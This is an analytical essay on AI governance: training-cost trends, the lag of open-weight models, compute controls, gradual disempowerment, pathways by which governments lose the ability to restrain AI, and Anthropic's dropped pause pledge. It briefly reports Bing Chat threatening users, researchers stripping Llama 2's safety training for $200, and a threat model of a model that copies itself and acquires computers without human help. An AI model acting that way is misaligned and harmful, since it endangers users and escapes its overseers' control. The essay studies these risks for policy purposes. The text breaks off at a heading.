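Two older cases are closest to the first row. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. At those rates, the fall from $100 million to $1 million would take between three and a half and four years. But Mosaic's figure is a company's claim about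 its own product, and neither case covers the methods developers have used since 2022.

The calculation covers only the compute for one successful training run. A newcomer also has to pay engineers, collect data and run experiments that fail. Leading companies publish less about their methods than they used to, so newcomers may not benefit fully from improvements to them. A company with exactly $1 million would therefore probably have to wait longer than the table suggests to train a model from scratch.

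### The lag of open-weight models

Most actors don't need to train a model from scratch, because they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on suitable hardware. Only the developer pays for the training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

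Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capabilities index, they trailed by an average of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months and about 7 points. The difference is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

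The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on cyber capability tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Four months may be too low as a general estimate of the lag. At their recent pace of about 14 points a year, closed models would take almost seven months to gain 8 points. The two estimates can differ because scores jump when companies release new models. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis that compares public tests with private ones, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

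Even eight months is much shorter than the 3.2 years in the first row of the table, because the lag is the time until someone else has trained and published a similar model, while the table gives the time until a small company could train the model itself. In seven months, the cost of matching a $100 million model would fall to about $43 million at the lowest rate of efficiency growth and about $8 million at the highest. So the developers of the best open models probably have large budgets too, unless they save a great deal by training on the closed models' answers.

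Access therefore depends heavily on the decisions of a few well-funded companies. The lag could grow from months to years if they stopped publishing their models' parameters, and it would disappear if a leading developer published its best model on the day it finished training. Publishing a model is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

The AI Act took 63 months to get from proposal to enforcement. If a closed model had gained a dangerous ability on the day of the proposal and open models had followed seven months later, people could have downloaded models with that ability for more than four and a half years before enforcement began. A government that wants to act before an ability spreads this way would have to use powers it already has or reach an agreement with the few companies that might publish such a model.

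### What compute policy can decide

A government might try to prevent this spread by controlling compute, for example by restricting who can buy advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that such policies may influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, to whom and for what purpose. They raise this as a research question, but it follows if efficiency gains keep lowering the cost of training.

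Suppose a policy makes compute ten times as expensive for a group of buyers. If the cost of a given performance falls 4.2-fold a year, the policy delays them by ln(10) ÷ ln(4.2), or about 1.6 years. If it falls 84-fold a year, the delay is only about six months. Any fixed price increase eventually stops keeping these buyers from a given capability, although they remain behind buyers with cheap compute.

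A delay could still be valuable. In 1.6 years, software companies could repair flaws that a new model can find, and laboratories that make DNA to order could start checking their customers. The policy also determines who has the capability in the meantime. The delay is useful if hospitals and software maintainers get the capability before criminals do, even though it eventually spreads.

A policy could keep a capability out of reach permanently only if costs stopped falling or the government kept tightening its controls. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a compute limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold performance at the same level. After five years the limit would be 1/243 of its original size and would affect far more people. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, partly to protect privacy, so they expect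 some risky capabilities to become achievable with ungoverned compute.

The delay is also shorter for capabilities that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. And once a company has published a model, others can change it cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who spent $200 removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, which Meta had tested extensively before release.

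Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a weapon design is of little use without enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to the equipment that enriches uranium, but note that the comparison fails once a developer publishes a model. Anyone who downloads the model gets the result of the expensive training, much as if they had received enriched uranium along with the design.

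### Dependence on AI

People can also lose control while access stays limited to a few actors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare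 this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

Competition could push everyone to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country may fear falling behind its neighbours for the same reason. People also stop training for work that they expect AI to do, so an employer that later wants to go back to human workers has fewer to hire. State support for everyone who has lost their wages can shift the problem elsewhere, because it makes citizens more dependent on the state at a time when the state depends less on them.

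Dependence on AI can grow without anyone choosing it. Suppose a tax office with 1,000 caseworkers introduces an AI system and then reduces its staff by 20 per cent a year. After five years, 328 caseworkers remain. If the office can train 100 new ones a year, it would need almost seven years to go back to working by hand. After eight years, 168 remain and it would need more than eight years. The office could still switch the system off easily, but most taxpayers would then go without an answer.

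Officials can estimate how long each institution would need to return to its old way of working, much as banks estimate how long they could operate without a supplier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as the share of national output that AI produces and the share of major company decisions that it makes. A rising return time would be a sign that a government was losing the option to go back.

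The most serious objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI well before that, possibly because of what they fear it will do. This might reverse the slide or lead to a serious conflict of a different kind.

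Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with automated police would have less to fear from protest. This explains why resistance might fail, but it doesn't explain why nobody would resist. The history of leaded petrol gives some support to both sides, because its critics won, but only after the industry had controlled the research for decades.

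Another objection is that handing over decisions may be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI which reliably pursued human goals might decide better and even give people more control over their situation. The essay also asks why society could not deal with problems as they emerge. In the tax office example, that would depend on how long the response took. If officials noticed a fault within a year, 800 caseworkers would remain and going back would take two years. If the fault took eight years to lead to a rule, as the total delay might be for the fall in junior hiring, little of the old system would remain.

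The full argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which ends with people unable to meet their basic needs, depends on a long chain of steps that nobody has observed together. There is much better evidence for the first steps, because organisations dismiss staff whose work a machine can do and find it hard to rebuild lost skills. A government can prepare for this dependence, for example by requiring essential services to practise working without AI, whether or not it accepts the rest of the argument.

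### Barnett's pathways

Barnett's paper *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, covering both access and dependence. He asks what would make restraint impossible or very costly if governments later decided they needed it.

Under the kind of restraint he has in mind, countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the threshold and check one another's compliance. The 15 pathways are developments that would weaken such a system. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

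| Group | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Chips spread too widely to track | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker training thresholds | Algorithms become more efficient | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or publishes one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Political obstacles | Society depends on AI, or companies gain influence | 0 | 2 | 3 |

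In his view, only five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in methods: continued algorithmic progress and entirely new approaches, including using more compute after training. Nobody can make researchers forget a method. The other three are developing a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can copy itself and acquire computers without human help. Developing a dangerous model is in this group even if the developer keeps it secret, because software is easy to copy and there is no reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

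Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult but not impossible to reverse. He thinks governments could make restraint politically easier by letting people keep using existing systems and restricting only the training of more dangerous ones. A tax office, for example, could then keep its software, so a government might be able to limit frontier development even after most institutions relied on AI.

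Several of the pathways by which control spreads make others worse. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs, so chips that governments have lost track of become a bigger problem. Countries that refuse inspections make every other kind of monitoring less reliable. A government that assesses each pathway separately could therefore underestimate how quickly its options are shrinking.

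Barnett also claims that nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or, before a developer trains a model, what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to keep their options open.

That conclusion needs an estimate of the risk, because without one the same argument would have justified acting in 2010 or at any other time. If the ability to restrain AI is worth 100 to society and there is a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it for good, a measure that removes that risk for a year is worth up to 5. If the yearly chance is 0.5 per cent, the measure is worth only up to 0.5. Nobody has a good estimate of this chance, but the calculation supports cheap measures much more strongly than expensive ones, and Barnett presents his recommendations as relatively cheap.

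His ratings are one author's judgments. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and he built the list around a system that could enforce a halt. He acknowledges that governments need to monitor training less closely if they accept less certainty and rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports. A country that only wanted to know what its developers were doing could lose several of these abilities and still find out.

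### Evidence that control will stay concentrated

The production of AI chips is still very concentrated. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and that a handful of suppliers provide their most important equipment and materials. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that some steps in the supply chain depended on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers made each of the civilian goods that governments control because they could help to build nuclear weapons. Chips for AI data centres were only about one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022, so a government could monitor them without affecting ordinary computers.

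Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the amount elsewhere grows with the total even if its share stays the same. If 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 was outside large, known sites, that was one million. If the total tripled at the same share, it would be three million. A large training run can take as few as 16,000 such chips, so even a small share could matter. Export controls can also make computing power less concentrated over time, because they give the countries they exclude a reason to build their own supply chain.

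The cost of training the best models has risen quickly, from at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.6-fold a year. After three years, a company still spending $100 million would have only about 1/46 of the leader's compute. So the number of companies able to train the most capable models can shrink even as last year's capabilities become common.

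Spending on the largest training runs can't keep growing this fast for long. Sastry and colleagues cite a projection that the largest run would cost about 2.2 per cent of US GDP by 2032, similar to the Apollo programme's share in a year. When spending slows, the leaders will lose part of their advantage. Rising costs are therefore a good reason to expect a few companies to reach the next dangerous capability first, but they give little reason to expect that no one else will have it five years later.

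Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a different case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from adoption by people and organisations, which they expect to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

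This is good evidence against rapid dependence, although the survey is more than two years old. If the tax office cut its staff by 3 per cent a year instead of 20, it would still have 784 caseworkers after eight years and could return to manual work in just over two years. A government would have time to notice and correct a problem.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about how fast access spreads. A hospital may spend years approving a system that a fraudster starts using on the day it is released. A few hundred fraudsters can do a lot of damage without showing up in statistics on working hours.

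Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose attempts to restrict AI to a few actors. They consider such restrictions hard to enforce and think relying on a few developers makes society fragile, because one leak or failure could affect everyone. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm regardless of who has the technology. Email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

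The short lag of open-weight models strengthens the case for resilience, since a defence that works only while criminals lack a capability may not work for long. But resilience also takes time to build. Suppose that closed models can imitate voices well enough to fool a bank's telephone security, and that their developers can block most misuse until open models catch up seven months later. If the bank needs 18 months to replace its system and starts at once, its customers are exposed for 11 months. If it waits for the first frauds with open models, they are exposed for 18 months. A restriction that delayed the open models by a year would prevent this exposure, but only if the bank had started when closed models could first imitate voices this well.

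## Choosing between waiting, preparing and restricting

A government concerned about AI-enabled fraud can wait and rely on the fraud laws it already has, or it can restrict AI, for example by delaying the release of open models for a year. Banks can prepare by replacing their telephone security before the fraud begins. These three responses differ in the burdens they impose now, how easily a government can undo them, how much evidence they require and what people lose if the forecast is wrong.

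| | Rely on existing law | Build information and legal capacity | Restrict development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost now | Almost none | Public money and some paperwork | Delayed products and lost investment |
| Ease of reversal | Easy until people depend on the technology | Fairly easy, though agencies and databases tend to last | Easy on paper, but lost years do not come back |
| Evidence needed | Proof of harm in each case | A plausible risk | Good evidence that the rule prevents more harm than it causes |
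| Loss if AI is more dangerous than forecast | Harm builds up while the government gets ready | Less harm, if the government uses its capacity | Least harm, if developers cannot simply move abroad |
| Loss if AI is safer than forecast | Nothing | The money spent | The benefits people went without |

Suppose a serious harm would cost society 100, and existing law would prevent none of it. Preparation costs 1 now and lets the government prevent 40 of the 100 if the harm comes. Restriction costs 15 now and prevents 80. Relying on existing law is best if the chance of harm is below 2.5 per cent, preparation is best between 2.5 and 35 per cent, and restriction is best above 35 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but the wide middle range helps explain why people whose estimates of the chance of harm differ by a factor of ten can still agree on preparation.

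### Relying on existing law

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. The institute's *Weekend Interview* describes this as the idea that society thrives when people can create things without prior approval. Thierer contrasts it with a precautionary approach, which requires them to ask first. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would make an exception for a technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat. Otherwise, he thinks experiments should go ahead and the law should deal with specific abuses.

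Much of the necessary law already exists. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, a statement to a US House committee, lists civil rights law, the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, powers to recall products, and liability for defective ones. A lender that uses AI to reject people because of their race breaks the same law as one that does so without AI. No legislature has to define AI first, so the rule can't go out of date the way the 1992 law on digital recorders did.

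Early rules can also do lasting damage. According to an article in Lawfare, they may entrench dominant companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.01 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends 20 per cent. Some start-ups will close, and repealing the rule later will not bring them back.

Existing law works well for fraud and discrimination but does little about slow, diffuse risks. A company breaks no law by hiring fewer junior staff, and neither does a school if its pupils gradually lose the habit of working things out for themselves.

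Relying on existing law can still involve new legislation. Thierer himself, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), urged Congress to act promptly on a national approach to AI. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. A promise not to regulate can be as hard to reverse as a regulation. Congress passed only 27 laws in all of 2023, so it would have struggled to lift the ban on state enforcement if it had proved a mistake.

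### Preparing without restricting

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree with Thierer that governments are bad at predicting technology. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing smoke from other fuels. But they point out that nobody would leave private purchases of nuclear weapons to the market. A technology with military uses on that scale will eventually need some regulation, so it is better for that regulation to be competent.

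The argument for preparing early has four premises. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to control it. Governments will have to oversee it in some way because of its importance to national security. And it takes years to build an institution that can oversee it well. If all four are true, a government that starts hiring only once the danger is obvious will have to regulate in a hurry, with little information and few experts.

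Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid burdensome rules for now and build the ability to make good ones later. Under their proposal, developers would report test results and incidents to a government office and publish their safety plans, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious risks. Governments would test models themselves, help companies guard against theft and, above all, hire more experts than they currently need.

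The proposal is radical because of how much it would spend. The argument for it is that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for if it has a 5 per cent chance of improving so large a transition. This is true if the improvement is large enough. An office that costs $84 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of helping is worthwhile only if success would be worth at least $1.7 billion a year. That seems plausible for an office that might prevent a major cyber attack, but the argument does not justify every AI project. The supply of experts is also limited, and every specialist who joins a government office leaves another job, possibly on a company's safety team.

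Narayanan and Kapoor reach some of the same recommendations from a very different forecast. They expect AI to spread slowly and distrust estimates of catastrophic risk, so they want governments to favour measures that help across many possible futures. They would strengthen society's general defences, increase technical expertise in government and require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. They disagree mainly with people who want to restrict who can have advanced AI.

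Barnett wants governments to prepare for a narrower purpose, so that they could stop frontier development if they ever decided to. He wants them to act early because people may not recognise the point of no return until it has passed. He recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

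Some of Barnett's proposals would restrict people now. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would affect a university that wanted its own machines even if no government ever ordered a halt. His proposals for reporting rules and diplomacy are much easier to justify to someone who doubts that a halt will be necessary.

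### Rules that produce evidence

Some politicians want proof of danger before they accept any new rule. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring evidence first can prevent that evidence from being collected. If only developers can see how their models fail, and no law requires them to disclose those failures, the public record will contain few of them, and legislators who read it will conclude that no law is necessary.

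The record is biased in other ways too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible fault can hurt the company in court. Companies that follow such advice will write down less about their own risks, so regulators will have less evidence to find.

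Casper and colleagues also cite the history of tobacco. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Cases like this show that an industry can abuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who makes such a call is stalling. Someone who looked only at swine flu vaccination would draw the opposite lesson.

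Their distinction between two kinds of rule is more useful. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, much as a ban on an ingredient limits a food maker. Process rules govern how a developer does it, much as food makers must print nutrition facts on the packet. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule reduces that ignorance.

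They list 15 process rules, including registering the largest models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare one developer's safety records with another's.

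*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as more disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and a system for collecting reports of harm after models are released. It also counts predictions, simulations and comparisons with other technologies as evidence, so a government need not wait for injuries before acting.

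Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and Casper and colleagues criticise that article as vague. But the two groups disagree less than this criticism suggests, because someone can consistently demand strong evidence for a ban and very little for a duty to report accidents.

A year without reported harm is good evidence of safety only if someone would probably have noticed any harm that occurred. A duty to report incidents makes that more likely, so it would be useful even if nobody had anything to report, provided that developers reported honestly.

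### The hidden costs of preparation

People who favour preparation usually say it is cheap. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. That is a tiny burden, but the burden of compliance isn't the only drawback.

Governments can use information for purposes they did not intend when they collected it. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army remove them from their homes and intern them. Congress also loosened the confidentiality rules for census data that year, so the legal protection did not last. A register of who owns AI chips could help catch smugglers, but it could also help a government take computers from its political opponents. The safest protection is to collect only what the stated purpose requires.

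Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal, partly because they think the US Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. They think their own measures, such as testing models and protecting whistleblowers, give officials much less scope for abuse. They are probably right about those two, but less so about requiring companies to report commercial secrets.

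Disclosure can also cause harm. A detailed account of how a company protects its models could help a thief steal them, and an account of a new training method could help a rival. Requiring companies to publish test results can reduce testing, because a company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability has no results to publish. Regulators can avoid this by specifying which tests companies have to run and keeping sensitive results confidential.

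Casper and colleagues also address the worry that reporting rules will lead to restrictions. They argue that this would happen only if people concluded from the information that restrictions were necessary, which is how democracy should work. But people can misread the information. For example, 50 minor incidents reported in a newspaper may alarm voters more than one serious fault recorded in a confidential file. Officials who publish incident reports therefore need to say how serious each incident was and how many people use the product.

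A government may also fail to use what it has built. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for their ability to deal with an epidemic. By the end of 2020 both had lost roughly 1,000 people per million to Covid-19, while South Korea, which ranked ninth, had lost fewer than 20. The index measured preparations such as laboratories and plans, which could not show whether leaders would use them quickly.

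The capacity to review AI models is also of limited use without the authority to act on the findings. The Federation of American Scientists says Executive Order 14409, an American order on AI, forbids any compulsory licence for developing a model. The order sets a 30-day window for government review but gives officials no direct power of enforcement, so they could not use it to stop a release even if they found a serious danger during the review.

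These problems greatly change the earlier calculation. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the government will use its capacity, preparation prevents 10 on average instead of 40, and is the best choice only if the chance of harm is between 10 and 20 per cent. If the capacity is certain to be used but misuse adds an expected loss of 2, preparation is best between 7.5 and 30 per cent. With both problems, it is never the best choice. The case for preparation therefore depends on clear limits to the new powers and a credible plan for using them.

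### Which low-regret measures deserve the name

A low-regret measure is one a government would not much regret taking if the danger never appeared. In 2026, IFP published 23 recommendations intended to be low-regret. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. IFP thinks the evidence does not yet justify slowing anything, but that the government should prepare for the possibility.

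IFP set five tests for its measures. They should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they should not slow the spread of existing AI. They should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and they should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

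Fifteen of the 23 seem to deserve the name low-regret, four depend on how the government carries them out, and four do not qualify.

| Verdict | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret | 15 | Disclosure by companies; legal duties to report incidents; funding and clear roles for government experts; risk guidelines; five projects on technology for checking compliance; cyber and biological defences; protection against theft of models; talks with China and other countries |
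| Depends on the details | 4 | Spying on foreign AI development; secret monitoring of foreign computing power; action against copying of American models; records of chip sales |
| Not low regret | 4 | Tighter export controls on chips; tighter controls on chip-making equipment; a major expansion of the electricity supply; faster approval of data centres |

The best candidates for early action are defences. IFP proposes spending $80 million a year on a system that looks for new pathogens in waste water, travellers and hospital samples. The system would detect natural epidemics as well as artificial ones, so its value depends little on forecasts about AI. The same is true of repairing old software, because criminals already exploit its flaws.

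Government expertise is also fairly cheap. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests AI models. If AI progress stopped, the government could cut the budget and move the staff. A prototype data centre that is very hard to break into would cost $37–50 million, and the government could use it to protect other secrets.

The case for funding the projects on checking compliance is less clear. They would develop ways for one country to confirm what another is doing with its chips without seeing private data. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on this, so a small programme could make a noticeable difference. The technology would have little use if no country ever wanted an agreement that required such checks, although companies might use parts of it to prove that they had kept customers' data private. It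 makes sense to pay for prototypes first and build a whole data centre only if they work.

The intelligence measures could alert governments to a foreign project that nobody would report voluntarily. They also give intelligence agencies more data and closer links to AI companies, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had abused either. A register of chip sales would be low-regret if it recorded only large purchases and the law limited who could see it.

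Export controls restrict another country's AI development. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to more than a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. If the danger never appeared, American companies would have lost sales and China would have had another reason to build its own industry, and lifting the controls would not undo either effect. The controls may still be good policy, but they need a stronger case than "minimal downside", IFP's main criterion.

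New power lines and data centres are physically hard to reverse. IFP notes that a transmission line takes about ten years to plan, approve and build. It includes both measures because it wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Customers would probably buy the extra electricity whatever happened to AI, but building data centres faster would also speed up the growth in compute that the government is worried about. Someone who thinks that growth is dangerous could greatly regret the faster construction.

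### Commitments made in advance

A government can decide now what it will do if a specified warning sign appears. For example, it could pass a law that requires independent security checks as soon as any model can break into a well-defended company network without help. Policy writers call this an if-then commitment. It has to specify the sign, who checks for it, what follows and for how long.

A commitment to require security checks only if a warning sign appears lets people with different forecasts agree on a policy. Suppose the checks would cost industry 10 units, and an optimist puts the chance of the sign appearing within two years at 2 per cent, while a pessimist puts it at 60 per cent. If the checks started today, the optimist would object that industry was probably paying for nothing. If they started only when the sign appeared, the optimist would expect them to cost 0.2 units. The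 pessimist would expect them to cost 6, but would also expect protection when it was needed.

Commitments to act when a given sign appears also save time. Most of the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement of the EU AI Act went into drafting, negotiation and transition periods. If a legislature finishes that work before the sign appears, only the final steps remain. But a bad test may miss the sign, and the commitment then gives false comfort. IFP therefore proposes that when a threshold is breached, officials consider moving researchers and chips away from the riskiest work, rather than impose a fixed penalty.

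Anthropic's pledge to pause shows how a commitment of this kind can fail. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safety measures required at each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safety measures. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy without the pledge.

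Anthropic's two main reasons for easing its safety restrictions were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to a statement reported by Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told *TIME* it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy allows more flexible responses.

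This reasoning is somewhat persuasive. If three companies were equally likely to build a dangerous model, one that paused alone would bear all the losses from pausing and remove at most a third of the risk. It might remove less, because its customers and researchers could move to the other two. A careful company that fell behind would also have less influence over how the industry behaved.

But competition was foreseeable when the company made the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The post acknowledges that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the pledge was firmer than it was. One reader commented that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports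 that many outsiders think the company broke its word.

The case suggests that a voluntary promise is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company's business, which is when the promise matters. A law is stronger because it also binds competitors, although a later government can repeal it, as President Trump did with President Biden's reporting rules. Legislators can make commitments harder to weaken quietly by requiring a public explanation and several months' notice first. Companies that will pause only if their rivals do should say so in the promise, so that nobody relies on more than they have offered.

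### Reviewing an early rule

A government that adopts a rule on weak evidence should expect to be wrong fairly often. An expiry date helps because the rule ends unless legislators vote to keep it. Its supporters then have to make their case again with better evidence, and a useless rule doesn't stay in force merely because nobody has time to repeal it.

The expiry date must allow enough time for the rule to have an effect. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years, but let people keep those they already owned. Shortly before the ban ended in 2004, Christopher Koper and colleagues reported to the Department of Justice that it was too early for a firm judgement about the ban's effect on gun crime, because millions of the older magazines were still in circulation. A rule on AI models would have the same problem if people could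 keep using models released before it took effect.

Before the rule takes effect, legislators should also write down what they expect it to do. They might predict that a duty to report incidents will bring in at least 20 serious reports in two years, that officials would otherwise have missed half of them, and that compliance will cost less than $5 million. If only two reports arrive, either serious incidents are rare or companies are hiding them. Inspections and whistleblowers can help show which. Without a written prediction, supporters could claim success either way, taking two reports as a sign of safety or 200 as a sign that the rule was working.

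The best test of whether a measure worked is usually a comparison with similar places that did not act. Suppose that fraud using imitated voices rises from 100 to 130 cases per million people in a country that requires banks to use better security, and from 100 to 160 in a neighbouring country that does not. If fraud would otherwise have grown equally fast in both, the comparison suggests that the rule prevented 30 cases per million, although the first country's figures alone would make it look like a failure.

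That assumption often fails, because governments tend to act first where a problem is worst. Companies may also apply one country's rule everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. For rules on frontier models, there may be no comparison to make, since a few developers supply the same models to most of the world. Officials then have to look for effects that come before any change in harm, such as faults that developers fixed because a required test found them.

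If a harm was unlikely to begin with, its absence is only weak evidence that a rule works. Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that their rule works. The harm has a 10 per cent chance of appearing within five years if the rule is useless, and a 2 per cent chance if it works. Five years without the harm are then almost as likely with a useless rule (90 per cent) as with a working one (98 per cent), so the officials should raise their confidence in the rule only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the harm had been 90 per cent likely with a useless rule, five years without it would raise their confidence to 91 per cent.

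Opponents of a rule make a similar mistake if they treat an absence of harm as proof that there was never any danger. The lack of accidents with recombinant DNA, for example, would not by itself have justified relaxing the guidelines.

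## Setting the threshold that triggers a legal duty

Most recent laws on advanced AI use a threshold to decide who has a duty to report, test or restrict AI models. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under closer scrutiny. For example, the Federal Reserve gives extra attention to US banks with assets of $250 billion or more, even when they are not in trouble, because their failure would hurt many people.

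### Choosing whom to examine

A compute threshold only helps officials decide which models to examine first. A model doesn't become dangerous when its training compute passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and one below that figure may still be dangerous.

A threshold has to match the risk more closely when it triggers a heavier duty. Suppose that developers release 500 models in a year, that 10 of them are dangerous, and that a thorough examination costs $2 million per model. Examining all of them would cost $1 billion. If the 25 models with the most training compute include 8 of the dangerous ones, examining only those 25 would cost $50 million and miss two dangerous models. A threshold that selects those 25 would be a good basis for requiring examinations but a poor one for a ban, which would stop 17 harmless models and still let two dangerous ones through.

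A threshold also makes legal duties begin abruptly, although the risk does not jump at that point. Models trained with 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are almost the same, but with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, only the second brings legal duties. If those duties are expensive, developers have a reason to stop just short of the threshold. Few will do so if they only have to fill in a form.

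### Comparing possible triggers

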